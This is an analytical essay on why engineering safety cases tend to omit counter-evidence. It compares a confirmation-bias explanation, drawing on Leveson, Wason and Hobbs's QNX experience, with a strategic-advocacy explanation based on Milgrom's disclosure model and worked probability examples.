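# Why safety arguments come out one-sided: cognitive bias or strategic advocacy

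## What a safety case is and what makes one one-sided

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The system may be a reactor, an oil platform, a signalling scheme or a piece of software. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. In Britain, a new defence, nuclear or rail system now needs a safety case before the authorities will approve it. Disasters such as the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform and the Clapham rail crash pushed other industries towards safety cases too. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) observes that safety standards of a sort already existed in both cases, but the designers and operators had failed to show that they had thought about safety thoroughly.

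Critics complain that safety cases tend to leave out whatever counts against the system. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, accepts in its *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) that this criticism may very well be fair. Among people who agree with it, some blame an ordinary failing of human judgement, while others blame the authors' need to get their system approved.

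### The parts, the people and the decision

A safety case starts with a top-level claim, usually that the system is acceptably safe. Nobody can show absolute safety, so "acceptably safe" means that the remaining risk falls below some tolerable level in a particular setting. The argument breaks this claim into smaller claims until a test result, a calculation or an operating record can support each one. Those results are the evidence. Kelly, an engineer at the University of York, complains that writers often neglect the argument, supplying hundreds of pages of failure analysis without explaining how it bears on safety.

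One of his examples concerns the control system of an industrial press. The top-level claim is that the control logic is free of faults. Two arguments support it: the logic meets all its safety requirements, and it avoids every identified software hazard. A lower-level claim is that the press can close unexpectedly, past the point of no return, only if a component fails. The evidence for this is a fault tree (a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident) and tests aimed at the hazard. The second argument covers only the hazards the engineers identified, so if they missed one, the press can still crush someone even when every step of the argument is sound.

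The organisation that runs a system, or hopes to, normally writes its safety case. In nuclear power this is the "dutyholder", the company responsible for the site. *Safety cases*, a guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wrote for its inspectors, makes the dutyholder both the owner and the main user of the case. The dutyholder may pay others to write the argument, but ONR expects it to be able to understand what they wrote. There is a decent reason for this arrangement, since the operator knows the plant and has to run it within the limits the safety case sets.

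The reviewer may be an independent assessor, a certification body or a regulator. SCSC lists several decisions that draw on the safety case over a system's life, among others whether to deploy the system, whether to change it, whether to collect more evidence and when to retire it. The decision to deploy usually involves the most money, and sometimes criminal law applies to it too. Under Britain's *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, a "current" safety case is one that the competent authority, meaning the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the Secretary of State acting jointly, has accepted. Under older HSE guidance, it was an offence to operate an offshore installation without an accepted case, and the operator of a production platform or the owner of a drilling rig generally had to submit one. So the party that wants permission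 writes, or pays for, the main document used to decide whether to grant it.

### Who chooses the argument

How much room this leaves the author depends on the style of regulation. Under prescriptive rules, the regulator sets the tasks, such as building to a code, running particular analyses and passing particular tests, and the applicant shows that it has done them. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and the best-known critic of safety cases, cites the American military standard MIL-STD-882 as an example in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a message to a mailing list of safety engineers. Anyone seeking certification under the standard must follow specific procedures and, she writes, "does not get to determine what type of argument they make".

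Such rules also rest on an argument for safety, though few people ever see it. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* traces it to the committees that write the standards. Their members presumably argue over what evidence would show a whole class of systems to be safe, then publish the list of evidence without the reasoning.

Under goal-based regulation, by contrast, the regulator states an outcome, such as that risk be as low as reasonably practicable, and the author decides how to show that the system achieves it. Most conditions on a British nuclear licence are goal-based, according to ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)* on safety documentation. ONR tells its inspectors not to insist on any particular approach or notation.

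Real regimes mix the two. Peter Wilkinson, who helped to regulate North Sea oil after Piper Alpha, makes this point against Leveson in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. British and Australian law sets rules for what an offshore safety case must contain, but the company decides on the contents and the arguments, subject to the regulator's scrutiny. Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University went further in *Fwd: NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a later round of the mailing-list exchange, and called the offshore law "very prescriptive" about what goes in. The two descriptions are compatible, because a law can dictate every heading in a document and still leave the author considerable freedom over what to write under each one.

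This freedom to choose the analyses can make a safety case one-sided, because the author's choice alone can leave out bad news. A compulsory test yields its result whether or not the applicant likes it. But prescriptive rules can also miss a hazard if none of the compulsory tasks would reveal it, and nobody has to explain why those tasks are enough for the particular system. Tracy White, a practitioner who took part in the same exchange, said that people trained under prescriptive rules write safety cases that argue the system is safe because they did x, y and z. It is not known which style yields safer systems. Habli and colleagues found very little serious research on whether safety cases are worth what they cost.

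### What "one-sided" means

Counter-evidence is evidence that lowers the probability that a safety case's top-level claim is true. Failed tests and newly discovered hazards usually qualify. A safety case is one-sided if it contains less counter-evidence than it would if someone impartial and competent had searched for evidence and reported what they found.

To judge whether a safety case is one-sided, we compare it with the one an impartial and competent author would have written. Nobody has written that document, so one-sidedness is easy to allege but hard to prove. The comparison has to assume an author with ordinary methods and an ordinary budget, because every safety case would fall short of what an all-knowing author could write.

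The definition also doesn't require equal space for each side. SCSC compares safety cases unfavourably with a court hearing, where somebody argues each side, and wants authors to look for favourable and unfavourable evidence "with equal vigour". That search may still find more of one than the other. SCSC also warns that a case devoted only to a system's faults would be biased in the other direction. ONR lists "balanced" among the qualities of an adequate safety case, meaning that the author recognises strengths, weaknesses, optimism, conservatism and uncertainty, and it too warns against excessive pessimism.

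A favourable safety case is therefore not necessarily one-sided. If the system is safe, an impartial author will find few problems and should list only a few. A case can also be one-sided even though its conclusion is true, as when an author hides a failed test of a system that is safe anyway. So neither a clean accident record nor an accident is enough to show whether the author was impartial.

Incompetence is harder to separate, because it can also make a safety case one-sided. Every hazard an author misses makes the system look safer than it is, even if nobody intended that. Mistakes in much other engineering work can go either way, as when a careless stress calculation comes out too high or too low. Leveson describes an air traffic control standard, written jointly by agencies and experts from both sides of the Atlantic, whose supporting analysis she found dangerously incomplete. Her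 team easily found important missing cases, and the probabilities seemed to have no basis. She attributed much of the problem to methods that assume only component failures cause accidents. A safety case based on such an analysis would be one-sided by the definition above, so anyone who wants to blame bias or strategic advocacy has to rule out incompetence and bad methods first.

Another fault is form-filling, the production of safety paperwork for its own sake. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to bring it about. In June 2026 the British nuclear regulator, ONR, replaced two older guides with a single one. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) says one purpose is to return safety cases to practical use, rather than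 have them produced mainly to satisfy a regulatory process. A form-filled case can still be even-handed; it might list every hazard in an appendix that operators never read. But the two faults often occur together. The official review of a fatal Nimrod aircraft crash, whose list of shortcomings ONR reprints, says that cases written only for compliance tend to give the answer the customer wants.

### Where counter-evidence goes missing

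Between a fact about the system and a sentence in the safety case there are three points at which counter-evidence can drop out.

A safety case can be one-sided because its author never looked for evidence against it. Nobody may have run the test that might fail, interviewed the maintenance crew, or asked what happens when two faults coincide. The case then lacks unfavourable evidence without anyone having hidden it.

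The author may also find a reason for doubt and explain it away. SCSC gives the example of an author who has spent months or years on a safety case and, as the system fails more and more often in service, rejects the suggestion that the original reliability analysis might be wrong. Authors can also explain problems away openly. Kelly's list of traps, which ONR also reprints, includes the "apologetic safety case", in which something does not quite work as intended "but it's OK because...". Sometimes it is OK, and an anomaly with a good explanation is no longer much of a reason for doubt. The fault is in accepting an explanation that an impartial engineer would have rejected.

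Finally, the author may find the counter-evidence, believe it and leave it out. Of the three, only this requires the author to know that the document is misleading. SCSC describes cognitive biases as unintentional and says that someone who deliberately overlooks contrary evidence is showing "a completely different human trait".

### Authors A and B

Suppose a system has ten hazards, all of which a competent and impartial search would find, but its safety case lists only six. For simplicity, assume that each hazard carries a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident per year, that the risks add up, and that the reviewer will accept a total of eight in a million. The system passes because the listed risks total six in a million, but it would fail if the safety case included all ten hazards.

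Author A finds only six hazards and reports all six, losing four at the first stage. Author B finds ten but reports only the same six, losing four at the last stage. Both are capable engineers, so lack of skill doesn't explain the omissions. The two documents are identical, and a reviewer with no other information will approve both. They are also equally one-sided, because the definition compares documents and ignores states of mind.

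The two explanations of one-sided safety cases are in effect guesses about what the typical author is like. According to the bias explanation, stating a claim in advance leads the author into confirmation bias, the unintentional tendency to seek, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour a belief already held. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) is the usual reference for the bias explanation. According to the advocacy explanation, authors are rewarded for getting approval and choose what to show.

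The four missing hazards are equally dangerous to the passengers or the plant's neighbours whichever author wrote the document, but the difference matters a great deal to a regulator or chief engineer who has to change how people write safety cases. Better training in how to look for hazards might bring A's list up to ten, but B's would stay at six because B already knew of all ten. A rule requiring authors to disclose every hazard they know of would leave A's list unchanged, since A already complies, while B would have to list all ten or break the rule.

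## The bias explanation: a stated conclusion steers the search for evidence

According to the bias explanation, which Leveson published in 2011, an honest and capable engineer who sets out to show that a system is safe will mostly find evidence that it is. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins think some of the usual objections to safety cases rest on false premises, but they count the risk of confirmation bias among the credible ones.

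Leveson makes the argument briefly in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, a set of lecture slides from about the same time. She says people focus on evidence that confirms their goal and interpret evidence to fit it. If the goal is to prove that a system is safe, they will concentrate on the evidence for safety and build an argument from that. She adds that people can always produce evidence that something is safe, whether or not it is.

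Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

- The author settles on the conclusion, that the system is acceptably safe, before gathering the evidence.
- People who start from a conclusion look mainly for support for it.
- Engineers who write safety cases are no different from other people in this respect.
- Nothing in the way they write a safety case makes up for it.

If all four are true, safety cases will tend to be one-sided even where nobody stands to gain from approval.

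### Does the conclusion come first?

Almost every safety case author expects to conclude that the system is safe. White, who has written a number of safety cases, admitted as much on the System Safety mailing list in February 2014 and asked whether anyone would begin without that expectation. But the expectation can only steer the search for evidence if the author still has evidence to find when they start.

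Les Chambers, another engineer on the list, had written the safety case for an environmental control system in an underground railway in Asia. The project employed fifty people and ran for three years. Throughout, the team logged each hazard they identified, what they did about it and the evidence that they had done it. At the end, Chambers checked that the team had dealt with every entry and summarised the programme in a safety case. The log was already written by then, so the top-level claim could affect what Chambers took from it but hardly what it contained.

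An engineer who writes down the claim on the first day and then plans tests to support it gives the claim much more influence. Some authors do start early. Habli and colleagues call false the premise that companies only ever produce safety cases at the end of development. Leveson's argument therefore applies most strongly to safety cases that begin early. This is a little awkward, because starting early is otherwise good practice, and Leveson herself complains that safety work often starts too late. She proposes starting early on the hazards and not basing certification on an argument for safety at all.

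### What the psychologists found

The psychologist Peter Wason reported the classic experiment in *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task* (1960). He told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. He told them whether each set fitted, and asked them to announce the rule once they felt sure of it.

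In Wason's experiment, a typical participant guessed that the numbers had to go up by two, tried 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and was told both times that the numbers fit the rule. The participant then announced the guess as the rule, but the real rule was any three numbers in ascending order. Only about a fifth of the participants got it right at their first announcement. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, because those numbers break the guessed rule but fit the real one.

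(Another of Wason's experiments also has a claim to be the origin of the idea. Denis Besnard, who joined the mailing-list discussion late, pointed to the task in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a statement.)

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha (1987) showed in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that Wason's number game does not by itself demonstrate that people avoid evidence against their beliefs. The participants were following what Klayman and Ha called a positive test strategy, which means they tested cases where their hypothesis predicted a "yes". Someone can do this while hoping to find out that the hypothesis is wrong. Whether the strategy can reveal a mistake depends on how the hypothesis relates to the actual rule.

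In Wason's game, the guess was too narrow. Any three numbers that go up by two are also in ascending order, so every positive test was bound to get a "yes". If the rules were swapped, so that the real rule was "numbers that go up by two" and the participant guessed "any ascending numbers", a single positive test could refute the guess. Trying 1, 2, 3 should get a "yes" if the guess is right, but the answer would be "no". Trying 3, 2, 1 would teach the participant nothing, because the answer would be "no" under either rule. Klayman and Ha argued that positive testing is often sensible in real life, particularly when what one is trying to predict is rare.

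A claim of safety resembles the swapped game. Suppose the claim is that a system is safe in all its intended operating conditions. If the claim is false, some of those conditions are dangerous, and an engineer who runs the system in one of them, expecting it to be safe, can see it fail. Running the system outside its intended conditions can't refute the claim. Critics of safety cases therefore need more than the 2-4-6 experiment, because positive tests can expose a false claim of safety even though they could never expose the mistake in Wason's game.

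The original game is a good model for lists of hazards, though. Suppose an engineer believes that a list is complete and checks it by confirming that each item is dangerous. Every answer may be "yes", and the engineer will learn nothing about a hazard that isn't on the list. The argument for Kelly's industrial press had this weakness, because one branch covered only the hazards the engineers had identified.

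The best-known survey of this research is Raymond Nickerson's *Confirmation Bias* (1998). Nickerson used the term for selectivity that people are unaware of, and distinguished it from a lawyer deliberately building a one-sided case, though he conceded that the line is hard to draw in practice. He counted several habits as confirmation bias: fixing on a single hypothesis and neglecting the alternatives, looking for cases that fit it, giving favourable evidence more weight than it deserves, and seeing patterns one already expects.

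Klayman and Ha's defence of positive testing covers only the choice of tests. It does not apply to an engineer who runs the right test, sees a strange reading and decides that the sensor must be faulty. Leveson's argument covers interpretation as well as search, so the wider research that Nickerson reviewed supports it better than the number game does.

### A hundred operating conditions

If expecting success does no harm in itself, a biased search must go wrong through the engineer's choice of which conditions to test. That choice can have a large effect, as an example shows.

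Suppose a system has 100 operating conditions. The engineers know 80 of them well and are unfamiliar with the other 20, which include all 5 dangerous conditions. The budget covers 20 tests, each in a different condition, and a test in a dangerous condition always reveals the danger.

If the engineer draws the 20 conditions at random from all 100, then 80 conditions go untested, and the tests miss the danger entirely only if all 5 dangerous conditions fall among those 80. The probability of that is

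(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96) ≈ 0.32.

So random testing finds at least one dangerous condition about 68% of the time. If the engineer draws all 20 tests from the familiar conditions, they never find one, and the engineer can report 20 successes out of 20 in the safety case.

The engineer can avoid this without giving up familiar conditions. With 15 familiar and 5 unfamiliar conditions, the chance of missing everything drops to about 19%, which is already better than random. With ten of each, it is under 2%.

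In all these versions the engineer may expect every test to succeed, but only the choice of conditions affects the numbers. That choice matters only because the example puts the danger where the engineer isn't looking. If the 5 dangerous conditions were equally likely to be anywhere among the 100, testing 20 familiar conditions would work as well as testing any other 20. But familiar conditions are probably safer on the whole, since engineers have had time to notice and fix what goes wrong in them.

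The example doesn't show why an engineer would stick to the familiar conditions. Perhaps, as the bias explanation holds, setting out to show that the system works brings to mind the places where it has worked before. But the test rig may suit those conditions, the customer may use them every day, or they may be cheaper to test. An engineer with no view about whether the system was safe might choose the same twenty for any of these reasons. So a lopsided set of tests isn't by itself evidence that a stated conclusion steered anybody. To get that evidence, one would have to change the conclusion and see whether the tests changed too.

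### Ladkin's objection to the term

The mailing-list dispute was about whether any of this applies to safety cases. Ladkin, who called himself a fundamentalist about the term "confirmation bias", raised the sharpest doubts in *Fwd: Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014). By his definition, you believe something, act as if it were true, find that the world goes on as if it were true, and believe it more firmly just because of that.

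His example was the local vicar, who often raced down the hill on his child's mountain bike two minutes before the Sunday service, towards a street where few drivers kept to the speed limit. No car had ever happened to be in his way, so he kept doing it.

Taken this way, the term describes people who already rely on a safety case and has little to do with how anyone writes one. Ladkin added that if the world behaves as though the safety case were true, the developers have achieved their aim. The example of the vicar gives good reason to doubt this, since a run of uneventful Sundays is weak evidence that the street is safe.

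Leveson replied that this was not the definition psychologists use, and asked for references. She was right about the definition, because Nickerson's usage is much broader than Ladkin's and plainly includes someone who looks for evidence selectively. Ladkin responded with a study that, he said, had established that confirmation bias played no role in people's ability to detect logical fallacies. The study doesn't support his definition, and it has little bearing on authors, because spotting a bad inference in a finished argument is a different task from deciding what evidence to collect.

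Derek Jones, a software researcher, found another definition of confirmation bias in the *MIT Encyclopedia of the Cognitive Sciences*: people run experiments whose results their hypothesis predicts. Ladkin attributed this to authors using fashionable terms loosely. He was partly right, because the definition describes positive testing, which Klayman and Ha showed is not necessarily a bias.

The two men also disagreed about whether someone who reaches the right answer can have been biased. Ladkin thought it very hard to argue that they had been. He cited the physicist Robert Millikan, who assumed that the electron has a single fixed charge, looked for it and found it. Jones held that bias doesn't depend on whether the answer turns out to be correct. Jones's view is more useful for safety cases. An engineer who tests only the familiar conditions has searched badly even if the unfamiliar ones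 turn out to be harmless, and when the decision is made, nobody will know whether they are.

### Would the bias be the same under any regime?

The next day Ladkin made an objection that doesn't depend on definitions. An assessor has much the same material to work with under a safety-case regime as in civil aerospace certification: documents full of arguments and evidence, and perhaps a couple of the people who wrote them. Ladkin concluded that any psychological effect would occur "equally in both circumstances". He also worked closely with between six and twelve people who assess safety-critical systems for a living, mostly under safety-case regimes, and saw no difference between their approach and that of civil aerospace assessors.

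This argument is about reviewers, while Leveson's is mainly about authors. Even if two people read identical documents in the same frame of mind, one of the documents may have come from a worse search for evidence. But Ladkin also mentioned that he knew companies that presented the same case for the same equipment under both regimes. If that is common, the regime can't make much difference to what authors collect. However, a company that needs both approvals may have gathered its evidence to satisfy the more demanding list of required tests, then reused it.

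Leveson had stated the opposite view two days before Ladkin objected to the term. Chambers had suggested that every regime is open to confirmation bias, because in every regime a developer chooses facts to show a regulator. Leveson replied that a required process "is not subject to confirmation bias", because the developer follows it and can't choose what to tell the regulator or ignore negative evidence.

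Chambers answered with a story about a road tunnel. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, required a hazard analysis, so the developer gathered a group to do one. A consultant who had an impressive reputation in tunnel safety but had never operated a tunnel produced a spreadsheet of standard hazards, and the group worked down it, assigning each a probability and a severity.

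About an hour into the discussion, a few people at the back walked out. Chambers ran after them and found that they worked in operations and were leaving because nobody was listening to them. They explained that in Australia the most frequent hazardous event in such tunnels is an oversized vehicle hitting the entrance and throwing wreckage onto the traffic behind. The others at the meeting hadn't taken this seriously, and it wasn't on the list.

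In Chambers's telling, the regulator then asks whether the developer carried out a hazard analysis and whether suitably experienced people performed it. The developer answers yes to both, supplies the consultant's CV and gets a tick. Nobody mentions the operations staff. (The hazard did go on the list later.)

The story is one engineer's recollection, and the conversation with the regulator reads like a composite. Still, it is enough to show that a required process can omit the most common hazard while fully meeting its standard. The rule required a hazard analysis but didn't specify whom to invite, whose list to start from or when to stop, and any of those choices can make the search one-sided.

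It is less clear that the story shows confirmation bias, because nobody in it seems to be defending a conclusion that the tunnel is safe. The people at the meeting deferred to an expert and worked through the list in front of them, and that alone may explain the result. Another contributor described experiments in which experts looked at fault trees with whole branches removed and failed to notice how much was missing. Chambers also thought that developers answer a regulator's questions in whatever way makes them look best, which sounds more like advocacy than bias.

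So Leveson overstated her case, but Chambers didn't refute a weaker version of it. A compulsory test removes at least the choice of whether to run it, and in the example of the hundred conditions, a rule that forced the engineer to try ten unfamiliar ones would make a very large difference. How much this helps in practice depends on how many choices are left. In her slides, Leveson calls MIL-STD-882, the military standard she prefers, "tailorable". Only some of its tasks may apply to a given system, the developer writes the safety plan for the customer's approval, and the standard specifies what to do but not how. Wilkinson accepts her point about bias but sees the same difficulty with prescriptive rules, which in effect imply that whoever follows them will be safe.

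Chambers had asked her for a real example of a prescriptive regime reducing the bias. She didn't give one, and said she had no more time or tolerance for email discussions.

### Engineers and the evidence in front of them

The psychology experiments mostly used volunteers solving an unfamiliar puzzle with little at stake. Engineers have training, colleagues and procedures, any of which might protect them from the bias. Ladkin, who had taught logic for decades, said he had not really seen confirmation bias affect how students assess arguments once they had learned the material. But Reiman and Rollenhagen, who have written about bias in safety management, point out that even major accidents have not always persuaded people that their theories of safety were wrong. People explain the accident afterwards to fit what they already believed.

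There is also some direct evidence that authors leave things out. According to the contributor who described the fault-tree experiments, Greenwell, Knight, Holloway and Pease (2006) reviewed three safety cases, one for an underground repository and two for changes to European airspace, and found that evidence was missing from all of them. But we can't tell from a gap in a document what its author was thinking.

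White's experience is the best counterexample to the bias explanation. After a rail accident at Waterfall, in Australia, a commission of inquiry recommended an emergency door release for passenger trains. White set out to write a safety case for one such system, assuming that it made the train safer, but the evidence showed that removing or disabling it would reduce the overall risk. White gave up the claim, and remarked that an author who ignores unfavourable results is simply dishonest under any regime.

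This case refutes the strongest version of Leveson's argument, that an author who starts from a conclusion is bound to end up there. It doesn't show how often authors change their minds. White could report it because the search found the counter-evidence. An author whose search had missed it would have finished the safety case, believed it and had nothing to report. Accounts of this kind therefore make authors look better at correcting themselves than they are.

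### Hobbs and the wording of the claim

The most relevant evidence comes from Chris Hobbs of BlackBerry QNX, a company that makes an operating system for safety-critical products. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) claims that researchers have shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Neither Wason nor Nickerson showed this. Hobbs's own experiment tested whether the notation used to write an argument influences the argument's structure, not whether the top-level claim influences the search for evidence.

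Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, describes the experiment as providing "some evidence" that Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) leads to confirmation bias. GSN is a popular way of drawing a safety case as a diagram of claims with the evidence underneath. An author who uses it sets out to find an argument that the system is safe. The author can colour a claim yellow if counter-evidence casts doubt on it, but GSN provides no way to work out how that doubt affects the rest of the argument. This gives some support to the premise that nothing in the method corrects the author.

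The 2019 paper also covers QNX's own product, for which the company prepared six safety cases between 2010 and 2016. All six satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification, QNX instead asked its engineers to record every reason they could think of to doubt that the product was safe, and then try to eliminate each one. They found more than twenty problems that the earlier work had missed. Some were trivial, but others needed changes that would take time and led to thirteen formal requests, in which QNX admitted a departure from the standard and promised the certifier a plan to fix it.

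Programmers who submitted a code change for review had to publish the results of an automatic check along with it. When QNX asked whether they did so, they said yes, and an audit of randomly chosen reviews supported this. When QNX asked instead whether they could think of any occasion when someone hadn't, some described a problem that had been worrying them for a while. If a reviewer sent the code back for changes, the programmer didn't always publish new results with the next version. In another case, QNX discovered that a document warning customers of safety-related bugs wasn't always going out on schedule.

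These are good examples of what the bias explanation predicts. The programmers knew about the gap, but the people preparing the safety case didn't learn of it because they had asked a question that invited a "yes". Hobbs reports that nobody had intended to mislead. For each of the earlier certifications, QNX had also prepared two versions of the argument, one in GSN for the auditors and one as a network of linked probabilities for its own safety engineers. The second version could express doubt and was not written to impress outsiders, yet it missed the problems too. So neither the notation nor a wish to please the auditors seems to fully explain why the problems were missed.

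But this compares one company before and after it adopted a new method, and the writer works there and likes the method. QNX had no second team reviewing the same product the old way in 2018, so we can't tell how many of the twenty problems another careful review would have found. Hobbs admits that an ordinary audit could have caught the ones described in the paper. The programmers may also have spoken up because they finally had a chance to mention small worries, regardless of what the safety case was meant to prove.

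Leveson reports in her slides a comparable result with the same difficulty. An assessment of whether a new American missile defence system could launch by accident found so many ways this could happen that testing and deployment stopped for six months. In many of them, every component was working as intended. The analysts were looking for danger instead of trying to show safety, which fits her argument. But they were also independent of the project, and they used a hazard-analysis method she developed, which looks for unsafe interactions as well as failed parts. Any of these three differences could account for the result.

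Nobody seems to have run an experiment that isolates the effect of the top-level claim's wording. A researcher would have to give comparable engineers the same design, with the same known hazards hidden in it, and hold the method, notation, time and pay constant. Half the engineers would have to show that the system is acceptably safe, and the other half would have to find out whether it is. The researcher would then count the hazards in each report.

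## The advocacy explanation: authors are rewarded for approval

Both groups of engineers in that experiment would earn the same, whatever they found. Real authors usually gain if the reviewer approves the safety case. An oil company can't earn anything from a new platform until the regulator accepts its safety case, and a consultant who writes the case presumably hopes for more work from the company.

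The advocacy explanation also assumes that the author knows more about the system than the reviewer does, and that the reviewer will rarely notice if something is missing. Such an author does best by presenting whatever helps and leaving out the rest. Author B did this by listing only six of the ten hazards they had found.

The advocacy explanation doesn't require anyone to reason badly, so experiments on how people test hypotheses provide little evidence about it. The relevant research is mostly in economics, where theorists have asked what a reviewer should infer from an interested party's silence.

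### What reviewers can't see

There is some support for the premise that reviewers know much less than authors. Leveson, who advised the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, thinks no regulator can be an expert on every kind of argument an applicant might choose. She also doubts that people with anything like that expertise would work for a government salary. Companies keep many design details secret, so independent engineers can't check them either.

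She recalls a European regulator who accepted applicants' probability calculations because the systems in his industry had become too complex for his colleagues to understand. When she asked how they could know whether the calculations were reasonable, he had no answer. By her figures, Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as oil rigs in 2014, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations. An inspector responsible for almost sixty installations is unlikely to discover a test that the author never mentioned.

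After Leveson published her paper against safety cases, government employees, company lawyers and engineers began to call her. She came to believe that some American companies promoting safety cases wanted to escape the procedural standards that many US industries must follow. They seemed to think they could write anything they wanted in a safety case, use any design features they liked, and save the time and money that a rigorous hazard analysis requires. Most of these companies, she wrote, were in industries without a good record on safety culture.

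She described this as "only my personal experience", and it is weak evidence because she named no companies and people with stories like these are more likely to call a well-known critic. White, the practitioner who gave up on the train-door case, objected that anybody who thinks a safety case replaces regulation misunderstands its purpose. White argued that authors still have to justify their safety measures and will often rely on the same standards to do it. White may well be right about what safety cases are for, but didn't address what those companies hoped to gain from them.

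### Leaving out and lying

An author can mislead a reviewer without writing anything false. Suppose engineers run ten tests and the system passes five. If the author writes "the system passed these five tests" and doesn't mention the other five, the statement is true but selective, unlike "we ran five tests and the system passed them all," which is a lie.

The advocacy explanation covers both lying and selection, but it is mainly about selection, because selection is safer for the author. If the other five tests come to light, the author can say that they seemed irrelevant or that the equipment was faulty. An author who lied has no such excuse, because the test log alone proves the statement false.

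### Why silence can count against the author

Selection might not work on a reviewer who understands the author's motives. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a salesman who wants a customer to buy as much as possible, and suggested that the same kind of model fits a regulated firm and its regulator. The salesman can withhold any of his data about the product and be as vague as he likes, but he can't say anything false, perhaps because the customer can check or the law forbids it.

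Milgrom showed that when each side responds sensibly to the other, the customer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is bad for the product. The salesman then does best to reveal everything that matters. (Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument, in a working paper from 1980.)

Suppose the reviewer knows that the author has run ten tests. An author whose system passed all ten will disclose every result, because no other report looks as good. If an author is vague about the results, the reviewer can therefore infer that the system passed nine at most. An author with nine passes then does better to disclose them than to be grouped with authors whose systems passed three or four. Once authors with nine passes also disclose their results, the reviewer can infer that a vague author has eight passes at most. The same reasoning repeats until only an author whose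 system failed every test has no reason to disclose the results.

Milgrom's own proof is shorter. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he withholds data only if the customer will then rate the product at least as highly as the full data would justify. Withholding therefore never makes the customer's estimate too low. But a customer who allows for the salesman's motives is right on average, so withholding can't make the estimate too high either.

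### Ten tests, five passes

All this depends on what the reviewer knows about the missing evidence. Suppose, for example, that a safe system passes each test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.5, independently of the other tests. Before seeing any results, the reviewer thinks the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The author runs ten tests and shows the reviewer five passes.

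| What the reviewer assumes | Chance of this if the system is safe | Chance of this if it is unsafe | Reviewer's new probability that it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author ran only these five tests | 0.590 | 0.031 | 95% |
| The author ran ten and would have shown any five passes | 0.9999 | 0.623 | 62% |
| The author ran ten and the missing five are failures | 0.0015 | 0.246 | 0.6% |

Because the reviewer starts at 50%, the last column is the chance under "safe" divided by the sum of the two chances. In the first row, that is 0.590 / (0.590 + 0.031), or about 95%.

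The five passes are the same in every row. A reviewer who takes them at face value will probably approve the system. A reviewer who expects the author to select passes learns only that the system passed at least five of ten tests, as nearly all safe systems and most unsafe ones would. A reviewer who reads the missing results as failures is almost sure that the system is unsafe, because a safe system very rarely fails half its tests.

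The 62% figure corresponds to a second version of Milgrom's model, in which the customer can take in only some of the data. The salesman shows the most favourable items, and the customer assumes that the others are no better than the worst of those. If the worst item shown is a pass, the customer learns nothing about the rest from this assumption. A reviewer with a week to read several thousand pages is in much the same position.

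Letting the author choose which tests to report also makes mistaken approvals far more common. If the author can run only five tests, an unsafe system passes all of them about 3% of the time. If the author can run ten and report five, an unsafe system passes enough of them about 62% of the time. An author who can keep testing will eventually collect five passes whether or not the system is safe, and can report them without writing a false sentence.

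### When scepticism fails

Milgrom states that his result requires the customer to be able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", and so to tell when the salesman is holding something back. A reviewer can sometimes do this, for example when a standard requires ten named tests and the safety case covers five. But under goal-based regulation the author chooses the tests, and the reviewer may not know how many were run.

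Suppose the reviewer thinks the author is equally likely to have run five tests or ten, and that an author who ran ten would report five passes and nothing else. On seeing five passes, the reviewer should be about 71% confident that the system is safe. This is unfair to an honest author who ran five tests and passed them all, because that result would justify 95% confidence. It is also very generous to an author who ran ten and failed five. That author no longer has to explain why there are no other results, because an honest author who ran only five tests would have none to report either.

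Omitted hazards are harder to detect than omitted tests, because no standard can give the total number of hazards in a new system. A reviewer who reads B's list of six can't assume the worst about the other four without knowing they exist. A rival who had studied the same system could point them out, but safety cases rarely have such a rival.

Scepticism also fails if the reviewer is credulous. *Good News and Bad News* describes a customer who always keeps the salesman's motive in mind, and real people may be more trusting. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory test of a related model, in which a researcher can use private information to manipulate the choice of a sample to win an evaluator's approval. Participants playing the researcher behaved as the theory predicted, but the evaluators departed from it significantly. In theory, being able to manipulate the sample should sometimes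 hurt the researcher, presumably because a wary evaluator discounts the results, but in the experiment it always helped. This suggests that the evaluators didn't discount enough, although professional reviewers of safety cases may be harder to fool.

### Stopping while ahead

An author who hides nothing can still produce a one-sided safety case by choosing when to stop the research. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models this with drug companies in mind. A company pays for research that gradually produces noisy results, which tend to be favourable if the product is good and unfavourable if it is bad. The reviewer sees every result as soon as the company does. The company gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad, while the reviewer gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one.

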